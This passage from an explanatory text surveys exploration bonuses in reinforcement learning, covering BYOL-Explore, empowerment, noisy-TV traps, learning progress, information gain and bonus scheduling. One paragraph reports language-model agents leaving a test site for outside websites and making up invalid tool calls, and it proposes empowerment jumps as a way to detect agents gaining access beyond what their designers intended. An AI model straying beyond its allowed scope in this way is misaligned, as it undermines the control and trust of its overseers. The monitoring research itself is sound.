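In *BYOL-Explore*, Guo, Thakoor and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) later reported much higher scores with a bonus again based on errors in predicting the future. Their method trains an encoder to predict the output of a copy of itself, whose weights move 1 per cent of the way towards the encoder's after each training step. A network with a memory of past screens takes the agent's next actions and predicts the copy's output up to eight steps ahead in Atari games. The bonus for reaching a screen is the sum of the errors in all the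 earlier predictions about it.

The program then divides the errors by a moving average of their spread and gives a bonus only for those above the average. If every error halved, the bonus would shrink at first, then return to its former size as the moving average adjusted. The bonus therefore depends on how badly the agent predicts each part of the game compared with the others, so it can remain large even when all the predictions are good.

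On the ten Atari games that the team selected as hardest to explore, BYOL-Explore beat the average human score in eight, and a version trained on longer sequences did so in all ten. In Montezuma's Revenge, BYOL-Explore scored 13,518, compared with 4,554 for the team's version of RND, 300 for ICM and 160 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. Its score fell to 5,093 without the rule that rewards only above-average errors, and to 5,615 in the version trained on longer sequences. These figures are the highest scores reached at any point in training, so they don't show whether an agent kept playing that well.

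The team also trained the agent with the bonus alone. It outscored the average human in Alien, Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, but in Venture it scored 101 against a human average of 1,188. The results of the large-scale study were uneven in the same way.

The advantage was clearest in DM-HARD-8, a set of eight three-dimensional tasks in which an agent must use objects in the right order to reach an apple. The objects and their positions change in every game, and earlier agents had needed human demonstrations. BYOL-Explore did well on five of the eight tasks without demonstrations, while RND and ICM scored nothing on most of them. RND achieved the maximum score on one task, which mainly required navigation. Guo and colleagues argue that predicting random features encourages an agent to visit new places, whereas the other tasks required it to experiment with objects and tools. They say their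 method succeeds in environments with fairly deterministic dynamics, and name highly random games such as NetHack as a challenge for later work.

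## Empowerment as a reward for having options

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do next, whereas visit counts and prediction errors reflect its past experience. It is high where different actions reliably lead to different outcomes, and low where the agent is trapped or its actions make no difference. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general measure of control, so that designers would not need to invent a new reward for every task. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), Salge, Glackin and Polani describe the underlying idea that drives as different as accumulating money, leading a gang and keeping blood sugar steady may all be ways of staying in control of one's surroundings.

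### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose a room has a lamp and two buttons, one that turns the lamp on and one that turns it off. An agent presses one of them at random. Someone who doesn't know which button it pressed has one bit of uncertainty about the lamp, and someone who does know has none. The difference is the mutual information between the action A and the outcome S′:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

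H(S′) is the entropy of the outcome, calculated with the same formula as policy entropy. H(S′ | A) is the average entropy that remains once the action is known. If the lamp flickers at random whatever the agent presses, both terms are one bit and the mutual information is zero.

If an agent can turn a lamp on or off but always presses "on", the mutual information between its actions and the outcome is zero, because the outcome was never in doubt. The agent could still turn the lamp off at any time, and channel capacity includes this unused influence. It is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce in the same environment, so for the lamp it is one bit whatever the agent does. Engineers use the same quantity to measure how much information a noisy line can carry reliably.

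Empowerment is the channel capacity from a sequence of n actions to what the agent observes at the end:

E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

Here s is the current state, p is a probability distribution over action sequences, and Sₙ is the observation after n steps. An effect that the agent can't observe adds nothing to its empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe empowerment as the options "available and visible to the organism". Empowerment therefore depends on the choice of sensors. Salge and colleagues note that if the final observation includes only the agent's location, empowerment measures only the agent's influence over where it will be.

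The agent uses the maximizing distribution to calculate empowerment and doesn't have to act on it. Typically, it calculates the empowerment of each state it could enter next and moves to the one where empowerment is highest.

### Options on a grid

On a large empty grid, an agent can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. Two steps allow 25 action sequences, but several end in the same cell. Moving north and then south leads back to the start, and so does staying put twice. The agent can end at its starting cell, at one of the four neighbouring cells, or at one of eight cells two moves away, which makes 13. When every outcome is certain, H(S′ | A) is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells:

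| Position | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open space | 13 | log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 9 | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits |

An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore leave the corner.

Choosing among the 25 sequences with equal probability gives only 3.54 bits in open space, because five sequences lead back to the start and only one ends two cells north. To reach 3.70 bits, the agent must make all 13 cells equally likely by giving less probability to sequences that share an endpoint with others. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that the same is true in any deterministic environment with discrete states and actions. The paper describes the resulting distribution as an efficient way to explore everything within n steps, although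 its agent uses the distribution only for planning.

Random outcomes lower empowerment. Suppose that half the time a gust of wind drops the agent on one of the 13 cells at random. The agent can still reach all 13, so H(S′) can still be 3.70 bits. But someone who knows the agent's chosen sequence has 2.65 bits of uncertainty about where it will land, which leaves an empowerment of 1.05 bits. That is about as much as two reliable choices would give, and less than the agent would have in a corner without wind. If the gust came every time, empowerment would be zero.

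Empowerment also depends on how many steps it is calculated over. Belikov gives the example of an environment where the agent chooses between two actions, twice. The first observation is the same whichever action the agent takes, and the second shows whether its two actions differed. If the agent chooses at random and keeps no record of its first action, neither action alone carries any information about what it will observe. Together they carry one bit, which a two-step calculation includes but a one-step calculation misses.

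### Computing and estimating empowerment

For small problems, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the channel capacity by repeatedly adjusting a distribution over action sequences. Each adjustment compares the outcomes of each sequence with the outcomes overall and gives more weight to sequences with distinctive outcomes. On the grid, if all 25 sequences start with equal weight, one adjustment gives the right answer.

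The algorithm is difficult to use because it has to go through every sequence and every state. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences over five steps and almost 9.8 million over ten. In deterministic worlds, Salge and colleagues instead try a random sample of sequences and count the different endpoints. They used this method in a simulated world of blocks that the agent could rearrange, and agents with different bodies built noticeably different structures.

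Mohamed and Rezende replaced the full calculation with a neural network. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the uncertainty about the actions that disappears when someone sees where the agent ended up:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

A network q, called the decoder, learns to predict the action sequence from the starting state and the end state. Using its predictions in place of the true probabilities gives a variational lower bound, an estimate whose average can't exceed the true mutual information. For a sequence a that the agent selects with probability ω(a | s), the estimate is:

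log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ ω(a | s)

On the grid, two sequences lead to the cell one step north and one step east. Under the best distribution, each has a probability of 1/26. Given that the agent ends there, a trained decoder assigns each a probability of 1/2, which is 13 times as high, so the empowerment estimate is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Every other sequence gives the same result. If the decoder has learned nothing and assigns all 25 sequences equal probability, the average estimate is slightly below zero.

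The empowerment estimate, which serves as the reward, rises as the decoder learns. The decoder works much like the inverse model in Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module, but that module's bonus shrinks with learning.

Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates of empowerment, computed from images, with exact values in environments of up to 400 states, using five-step sequences. Both methods gave the highest values at the centres of a large room and a cross-shaped room, and near the doors in a two-room environment. In demonstrations with no task reward, one agent built a wall to hold back lava, and another kept away from a predator. When a key could open a door between two rooms, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door.

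Belikov notes that when actions are continuous, an agent that can choose them with unlimited precision can have infinite empowerment in a world without noise. If there is noise, the agent can increase its empowerment by making larger movements. He suggests limiting the range of actions and adding noise.

### Choosing in advance or reacting

The formula fixes all n actions in advance, which makes it an open-loop measure. Suppose the wind blows the agent into the left or right room with equal probability, and the agent can then stay or cross to the other room. If it has to decide before the wind blows, it is equally likely to end in either room whatever it decides, so its action gives no information about the final room. In the closed-loop version, it sees which room it is in before deciding, so it can choose where to end up, which is worth one bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic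 Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a closed-loop measure based on the agent's whole path. This measure is always at least as large as the open-loop one.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) makes empowerment closed-loop by replacing action sequences with options, small policies that can respond to what happens. The agent picks an option and follows it to a final state, and a network predicts which option the agent used. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the network gave the true option, minus the logarithm of the probability with which the agent chose it. If eight equally likely options lead to eight different rooms, the network can always identify the option and the reward is log₂ 8, or three bits. If two of them lead to the same room, the network can at best give each a probability of 1/2, and the reward for those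 two is two bits. Training therefore favours options with different endpoints. According to *The Journey is the Reward* (2019), closed-loop options achieved higher empowerment than fixed sequences.

This approach led to a family of methods for skill discovery, in which an agent learns a set of distinguishable behaviours without a task reward. One of the best known is DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need", which Eysenbach, Gupta, Ibarz and Levine introduced in 2018. DIAYN fixes the probability of each skill beforehand, so the agent can't stop selecting a skill during training. It also rewards randomness within each skill.

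These rewards don't necessarily encourage an agent to travel far. If it has only two skills, one that moves a step left and one that moves a step right, it already earns the maximum of one bit and gains nothing by going further. If it has more skills than there are nearby places to end up, it has to go further to earn the maximum.

### Estimates for language model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed a way to estimate empowerment for agents that read and write text. They measure "effective empowerment", the mutual information between an action and the state a random number of steps later, given how the agent actually behaves. An agent that always turned the lamp on would therefore score zero, although its true empowerment is one bit. Because one state can be described in many ways, the method converts text into lists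 of numbers before estimating this information.

In text versions of a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates agreed well with direct calculations. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, both performance and effective empowerment on the grid fell, the latter from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. In three of four areas of WebArena, a test of web browsing, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more task reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Across all four areas combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

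The exceptions show how influence can differ from success. In the Reddit tasks, a Qwen model performed poorly but scored fairly high on empowerment, because in 40 per cent of its attempts it left the test site for outside websites. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, smaller models scored higher on empowerment by making up invalid tool calls that produced many different error messages.

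In another experiment, the agent had to find a username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. Entering valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The negative value is an artefact of the estimate. Song and colleagues suggest using jumps in empowerment to detect when an agent gains access to more than its designers intended. They measured empowerment but didn't train the models to seek it, so the results don't show whether rewarding empowerment would keep a language model exploring.

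### A reward that does not fade with familiarity

The open floor has an empowerment of 3.70 bits on the first visit and on the ten-thousandth. Salge and colleagues explain that empowerment depends on the agent's possible futures, not its history, so it gives the agent a reason to act even when there is nothing new to learn. In this respect it resembles a task reward more than a novelty bonus. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes empowerment as an estimate of a state's value, with the same "exploitative nature" as ordinary value estimates.

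The open floor can therefore compete with the task indefinitely, like the side room that gave the maze agent a bonus on every visit. Suppose the floor gives a bonus of 3.70β at every step, where β is the bonus weight, and an exit next to it gives a task reward of 1 and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent leaves only if β is below about 0.027, no matter how familiar the floor has become.

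Mohamed and Rezende also mention the possibility of rewarding changes in empowerment. Ignoring discounting, the agent would then earn 1.12 for going from the corner to the open floor, lose 1.12 for going back, and earn nothing for standing still.

A lasting preference for options can keep an agent in one place. Belikov compares an agent that endlessly flips a switch with many settings to a person hooked on a computer game. The switch offers many predictable outcomes, so the agent has no reason to leave. Those outcomes may also be useless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant trying to maximize a person's empowerment can choose an interface with many irrelevant settings over one that lets the person achieve every goal they might have.

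An agent may even avoid unfamiliar places. Salge and colleagues point out that a place can seem random because the agent hasn't learned how it works. Its estimated empowerment there is low, so it stays away, although exploring might reveal more options. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which uses empowerment to encourage exploration, suggests that errors in the agent's model could instead attract it to states where its actions increase uncertainty.

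Belikov doubts that changing the agent's reward can prevent it from getting stuck, and proposes giving it a limited supply of energy. When the supply runs low, the agent loses control of its movements and its empowerment falls, so it has to leave its favourite place to recharge. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, had already tested a similar setup in a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner, where an agent died if it ran out of energy. Agents that sought five-step empowerment preferred the middle of a room, left it for the food when their energy was low, and repeated this "ad nauseam". The need for food made them move, but they visited only a small part of the grid. These agents always moved to the accessible state with the highest empowerment, so the result may not apply to agents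 that plan for empowerment over a longer period.

In a second simulation, a cart had to keep a pole from falling over. Agents that sought empowerment kept the pole nearly upright, where small pushes give the most control over what happens next. They made constant corrections but followed highly predictable paths. The little variety in their behaviour came from errors in the empowerment estimate, and it decreased as the estimates became more precise.

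Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared these agents with one that maximized the entropy of its own future actions. That agent entered all four rooms over time, and it visited every location on the grid unless each meal provided little energy. It also swung the pole through a wide range of angles. Its reward doesn't fall with familiarity either, but it has to keep varying its actions to earn it, whereas an agent that seeks empowerment only has to remain where it could do many things.

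## Noise, information and what the bonuses really reward

A prediction-error bonus should fade as the agent learns, but it can't where the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a television in the maze shows 1 or 0 with equal probability. The predictor's best guess for the next picture is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every viewing. In a corridor next to the television, the squared error is 1/n on the nth visit, so the agent earns a bonus of 1 on its first visit, 0.5 on its second and 0.25 on its fourth. After that, the corridor's bonus is smaller than the television's, and an agent with no other reward does best to keep watching the television.

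Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It arises because prediction error mixes reducible and irreducible uncertainty. If the predictor has seen only a few flips of a fair coin and guesses 0.7, its average squared error is 0.29. The coin's randomness contributes 0.25, which is irreducible. The poor guess contributes the other 0.04, which more flips would correct. An ideal exploration bonus would reward only the 0.04, but the program can measure only the total error.

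Count-based bonuses respond differently to the same television. A bonus based on visits to each place shrinks in front of it as it does anywhere else. A bonus based on how often each screen has been seen also shrinks if the television has only two pictures, but if it shows static, almost every image is new and earns the full bonus. According to *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), count-based bonuses reliably kept agents away from noisy televisions in earlier experiments in small grid worlds.

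Empowerment is zero in front of the television, because nothing the agent does affects the picture. If the agent has a remote control with one button that flips the coin again and another that leaves the picture alone, its empowerment is about 0.32 bits, no matter how long it has used the remote.

### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues built the television in their large-scale study of curiosity. Their maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one farthest from the goal. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. The agent could move forwards, turn 15 degrees either way or stand still. Without a bonus, it didn't find the goal in any trial. With a bonus for prediction error, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

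The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, whether the predictor used inverse-model features or random ones, though in long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. The inverse model should filter out images unrelated to the agent's actions, but here a change of channel shows that the agent took the switching action, so representing the change helps the model predict that action.

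Burda and colleagues did not notice this problem in their game experiments, but they warn that it can occur even without real randomness in the environment. A predictor that is too weak or lacks relevant information also makes errors that never go away.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a natural example in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks. The banks move to random positions whenever the car leaves the maze and returns. An agent with only a curiosity bonus learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it couldn't predict. Its score rose because new banks sometimes appeared on top of the car. A version of the agent that discounted noise covered much more of the maze but scored poorly.

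### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of prediction error. In the corridor, the error falls by 0.5 between the first and second visits and by 0.05 between the fourth and fifth. The error on the coin stays at 0.25, so its learning progress is zero, and the bonus stays larger in the corridor as long as the agent is still learning there.

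Learning progress is hard to measure from a single event. Suppose the coin comes up 1 and the predictor moves a tenth of the way towards it, from 0.5 to 0.55. If the program tests the new prediction on the same flip, the squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, although the next flip is no easier to predict. With this predictor, the apparent progress is always 19 per cent of the initial squared error, so the agent earns a smaller version of the original bonus and is still drawn to the television.

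Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid this by testing the predictor on new observations. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, also trains an error model, a second network that estimates how large the previous predictor's error would typically have been in the same situation:

bonus = expected log error of the previous predictor − log error of the current predictor

For the coin, the two terms are equal on average. Because of the logarithm, the bonus depends on the proportional drop in error, so halving a tiny error earns the same bonus as halving a large one.

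In Mountain Car, a continuous control task, Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. They then added an action that froze the car and produced random observations. Coverage with their method fell from 76.5 to 67.0 per cent, while coverage with inverse-model curiosity fell from 90.9 to 12.8 per cent. Their method had the highest coverage with the noise action, but four of the six alternatives had higher coverage without it.

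The bonus can also return, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge, where it shrank as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then rose sharply when the agent entered an unfamiliar area after about 20 million steps. The weakness of learning progress is that it depends on what the predictor can learn now. The predictor makes no progress on a corridor whose pattern is still too difficult, so the bonus gives the agent no more reason to study the corridor than to watch the television.

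### Information gain and disagreement

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. If q(w) is the probability the agent gave to a possible world w before the observation, and p(w) the probability afterwards, the gain is:

information gain = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

Suppose the agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. It earns one bit the first time it tries the handle and nothing if it tries again. It also earns nothing by watching flips of a coin it knows to be fair, because neither result changes its beliefs. If it suspects that the coin is biased, it earns something by watching until it has learned the odds. On average, the total can't exceed the entropy of the agent's original beliefs, so the bonus has to run out once the agent has learned everything it can.

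*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016), short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, applies this idea to neural networks. It uses a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The bonus is how much these distributions change after an observation. Calculating this exactly is impractical, so VIME approximates it by treating the distributions as independent bell curves. In simulated control tasks, VIME did much better than simple rules for random exploration.

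How well the bonus works depends on the quality of the approximation. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) describes a test in which VIME kept the same policy-learning algorithm but used a network with better estimates of its own uncertainty. Exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks. Hou and colleagues describe Bayesian methods as computationally demanding and hard to use with images. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, their own bonus is at least a constant multiple of information gain and is zero only when the gain is zero. Because this is only a lower bound, a larger bonus doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has learned more.

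Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Receding Horizon Curiosity* that bonuses given one step at a time also neglect the long-term effects of actions. To learn how a pendulum behaves near the top, for example, an agent may first have to swing it back and forth. Their method plans sequences of actions that should make the agent's model of its environment more certain. In three standard control problems, it learned an accurate model faster than agents with one-step bonuses for prediction error or information gain.

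Disagreement among predictors is an approximation that takes less computation. The program trains several predictors with different starting weights, and the agent's bonus is the variance of their predictions. If four predictors start with guesses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the coin, the variance is 0.05. With enough data they all approach 0.5 and the bonus shrinks toward zero, although each predictor still has a squared error of 0.25.

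In Mountain Car without noise, the disagreement bonus (which Hou and colleagues credit to Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gave the best coverage, 91.2 per cent, but its coverage was only 61.0 per cent with noise. Training several models also takes more computation. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that the models often converge on the same outputs too early, which would end the bonus before they have learned enough.

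### Subtracting the effect of chance

Another approach keeps prediction error as the bonus but removes the part due to chance. In the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the network predicts both the next screen and the variance of its own error:

bonus = squared error − η × predicted variance

Here η is a weight, usually 1 or 2. For the coin, the network learns to predict 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, so the average bonus is zero when η is 1. The training loss divides the squared error by the predicted variance and then adds the logarithm of that variance. This discourages the network from predicting high variance everywhere, because overestimating the variance raises the logarithm by more than it lowers the first term. In the basic version, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the true average squared error.

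The researchers tested this in grid worlds where one action replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random values. The noise hardly affected their agent, while an agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus visited far fewer states. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs, their agent beat both RND and ICM. Those two did better without that action.

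RND's target is fixed, but the predictor's error stays high if the television has so many pictures that it keeps showing unfamiliar ones.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their subtraction may not remove exactly the part due to chance. Its variance estimates may also become less reliable in unfamiliar places, where an exploring agent needs them most. In the Mountain Car comparison, their method covered only 33 per cent of the regions when there was no noise and 13 per cent when noise was added.

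Jarrett and colleagues use the outcome of an event to separate chance from novelty. Someone who bets on a six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. The rules of the game then explain the loss. If they didn't, the person would have something to learn about the game.

In their method, one network takes the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers that should contain only the random part of the outcome. A second network reconstructs the outcome from this list, the state and the action. The bonus is the reconstruction error plus a term that grows if the list contains any information about the state or action. Without that term, the first network could copy the entire outcome into the list, and the agent would receive no bonus anywhere.

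The researchers added this method to BYOL-Explore and tested it in a maze with several kinds of noise. When standing still made random pixels appear, the original BYOL-Explore agent stood still endlessly. RND also explored much less, while the new version explored as well as it did without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, with no task reward and with actions that sometimes repeated, the original made almost no progress and the new version found most of the rooms.

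Jarrett and colleagues also report a much higher score in Bank Heist and treat it as a sign of exploration. This is weak evidence because the trapped agent in the earlier Bank Heist experiment scored better than the one that explored. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the bonus vanishes when the networks can represent the environment and training has found the best settings. The proof doesn't establish how long that takes. The wider test on ten hard Atari games used only one run per game.

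### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the total improvement in the agent's predictions over everything it has visited. Suppose the error in one corridor falls from 1 to 0.6, then 0.3, then 0.1. The improvements of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 0.9, which is the first error minus the last. The program can therefore reward the agent for the whole improvement at the time of the visit if it can estimate the final error in advance:

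bonus = current error − estimated final error

A second network, the critic, makes this estimate. After each training step, it learns from the updated predictor's remaining error. The critic only has to learn how predictable each place is, which should be easier than learning what happens there. Two older bonuses are special cases of this formula. If the estimated final error is always zero, the formula gives ordinary prediction error. If the estimate is instead the error just after the next training step, the formula gives one-step learning progress.

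Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 900 cells, each with a display of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always showed the same pattern. In the other half, every visit produced a new random pattern. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and moved for 35,000 steps. The researchers then measured how well its model predicted the stable half. The table gives the average error over five runs, so lower is better:

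| Exploration method | Error on the stable half |
|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND, using the agent's location | 2.22 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND, using the display | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent with the prediction-error bonus learned practically nothing about the stable half. Visit counts also did badly, because they gave the agent as much reason to visit a noisy cell as a stable one. RND worked much like a count that generalizes to nearby cells when its input was the location, but it favoured the noise when its input was the display.

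The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5 per cent of the true noise level by step 400. Near the end, its agent spent 71 per cent of its time in the stable half. When the researchers gave the program the true noise levels instead, the agent spent 95 per cent of its time there and the error fell to 1.74.

This is good evidence that the learned estimate helps in a simple world, but the comparison left out ensembles and Bayesian methods, and the researchers have not yet tested the method in large visual environments. The world also had no internal walls, which made random movement unusually effective. By design, the estimated final error includes anything that this predictor can't learn. This keeps the agent from spending effort on patterns that are too difficult for the predictor, but it also means that patterns a larger network could learn count as noise.

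### The alarm and the display

When an agent in these experiments explores badly, the cause may be the bonus or the learning algorithm. Viteri and colleagues rule out the learning algorithm as a cause by calculating which policies would maximize each bonus.

Their main example is the machine with a randomly changing display, which also has an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. The agent already knows how the display works. At the start, it must choose permanently between inspecting and playing. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. If it plays, it never gets that answer, but it can use buttons to choose a digit, which the display shows in a random colour. In both modes, it can hear the alarm if it rings.

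Viteri and colleagues compare policies by the records of actions and observations they produce. One policy explores at least as well as another if a program could use the first policy's record, plus random numbers, to imitate any record the second might have produced. The imitated records must match the second policy's probabilities to any desired accuracy in every possible world. The first policy is allowed to take longer to collect its record.

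An agent that inspects meets this standard, because a program can copy the alarm observations from its record and simulate the display by following the known rule. An agent that plays does not meet it, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent. A program with only the playing agent's record has to guess what an inspection would have shown, and its worst-case error is 1/2. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2. A policy that always inspects therefore explores better than any other.

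Like pseudo-counts, bonuses for surprise and empowerment still favour the display. The surprise bonus is −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what it saw, so every random colour earns one bit, even though the agent's predictions couldn't be better. The best policies for this bonus never inspect, however patient the agent is. Empowerment has the same result because the ability to choose the digit is worth one bit whenever the display is active.

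In separate examples, rewards for varied behaviour failed in similar ways. With a reward for the entropy of the agent's actions and future states, like the one Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested, the best policies looked at the one informative observation only a third of the time. With DIAYN, they did so at most half the time.

Information gain favours inspection if the agent has a fixed deadline or discounts later rewards. In the example, the agent starts out believing that the alarm has an even chance of never ringing and that, if it does ring, each additional step of delay is half as likely as the one before. This belief has an entropy of two bits. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, which gives the agent one bit. An agent that plays instead gains information more slowly by listening for the alarm, so with any discounting its total is lower.

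Without a deadline or discounting, both agents eventually earn the full two bits on average. As the silence continues, a later alarm becomes increasingly unlikely, so the playing agent's average uncertainty shrinks towards zero. However long the silence lasts, though, the alarm could still come. Information gain therefore ranks the two agents equally, although only one of them can answer the question at any finite time.

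Bonuses that measure how far beliefs move can also reward an agent for learning less. Suppose the agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain favours the first choice, which gives four bits instead of three. But if the bonus is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 each time, for a total of 3.

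Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain without discounting always favours a better explorer when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent's starting belief gives each a nonzero probability. The same is true of the Brier gain, a related measure that uses squared probabilities. With infinitely many worlds, information gain needs further conditions, which the alarm example doesn't meet.

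The proofs concern agents that maximize the bonus perfectly, and an agent that is still learning may gather useful evidence before it reaches that point. A real agent also has to represent the possible worlds and update its beliefs correctly, which VIME can only approximate. The researchers construct another score that favours better exploration in every case, even with infinitely many worlds, but no general method can calculate it.

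## How bonuses fade and what they leave behind

An exploration bonus can fade because the agent has learned what the bonus rewarded it for learning, or because the designer lowers β while the bonus is still large. Learning depends on the agent's experience, while a schedule for β usually depends only on how long training has run.

### Learned away or scheduled away

In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove that bonuses based on information gain converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment's dynamics and rewards. They note that earlier work with these bonuses, including VIME, lacked such a formal analysis. A real agent can only approximate its beliefs, so its bonus may not follow the theorem exactly.

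A bonus that is certain to fade may still fade too slowly. *Go Beyond Imagination* (Fu, Peng and Lee, 2023) trained agents in mazes of rooms, keys and doors that the program rebuilds for every game. Its method, GoBI, predicts what the agent would see after each possible action and stores the predictions in a memory that it empties at the start of each game. The bonus is the number of new entries in the memory divided by √N, where N is the number of times the agent has had its current view since training began. The agent earns little in an empty room because it can predict most of the room from the doorway.

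New mazes keep producing new views, so N grows slowly and the bonus lingers. Fu and colleagues therefore also lower β as training goes on:

β after t steps = β₀ × (1 − ρ)^t

One study tested different values of the decay rate ρ in a maze with 12 rooms. At one in a million, β halves about every 690,000 steps. The bonus sometimes became tiny before the agent had first found the goal, and the agent then struggled to learn anything useful. At half that rate, β halves every 1.4 million steps, and the bonus stayed large enough late in training to distract the agent from the task. The study settled on a rate between the two, so in this maze a rate that was too fast was only twice one that was too slow. Across the study's 12 mazes, the chosen half-lives ranged from about 460,000 steps to 14 million. To pick a half-life, a designer needs a fair idea of how long the agent will take to learn the task.

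Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of how researchers compare learning algorithms, tested β in a much simpler world. The simpler world let them run each setting 100 times, whereas the main maze results for GoBI average four runs. Their agent started in a building with four rooms, where one goal was ten steps away and worth 5, and another was 17 steps away and worth 10. The bonus was β/√N for each action in each state, and β ranged from 0 to 5.

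With β at 5, the agent practically ignored both goals until the bonus had decayed. When β was too low, it settled on the nearby goal and was unlikely to explore further. Raising β made the agent spread its visits over more states and actions, but this effect weakened as the bonuses shrank. The right β also depends on the size of the task rewards. If the goals had been worth 500 and 1,000, a β of 5 would have had the same effect as a β of 0.05 has here. Jordan and colleagues conclude that the designer must account for all the rewards an agent will encounter, including those for mediocre behaviour. The designer often doesn't know these rewards in a new task.

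### When the bonus stays

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at every step, a television showing random pictures gives a prediction-error bonus of 0.25β at every step, and the agent can do only one of the two at a time. Discounting multiplies both totals by the same factor, so the best policy always does the task when β is below 4 and always watches the television when β is above 4. More training doesn't help in the second case, because the agent only becomes more certain that the television gives more reward.

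The threshold is lower where rewards are rare. If the task gives a reward of 1 only once every hundred steps, its average is 0.01 a step, and watching the television yields more than doing the task once β exceeds 0.04. Bonuses are most useful in tasks like this, but this is also where a lasting bonus most easily outweighs the task's reward.

A bonus can change the best policy even when the environment has no noise. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) used a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. Each square gave a bonus of β/n on the nth visit, and the counts reset every game, so the bonus did not fade over training. With γ at 0.995, waiting one step just before the goal lowers the agent's return by 0.005. With β at 0.025, the second visit to a square adds 0.0125, the third 0.0083 and the fourth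 0.0063, so the agent gains by waiting three times before it moves on. Forbes and colleagues call this procrastinating.

Lowering β to zero removes the problem, because from then on the agent trains on the task alone. Forbes and colleagues describe a method called PIES that guarantees the best policy for the task in this way, but they object that the agent then gets no help from the bonus for part of its training.

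### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged however large it is. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives a reward for the change in potential when it moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

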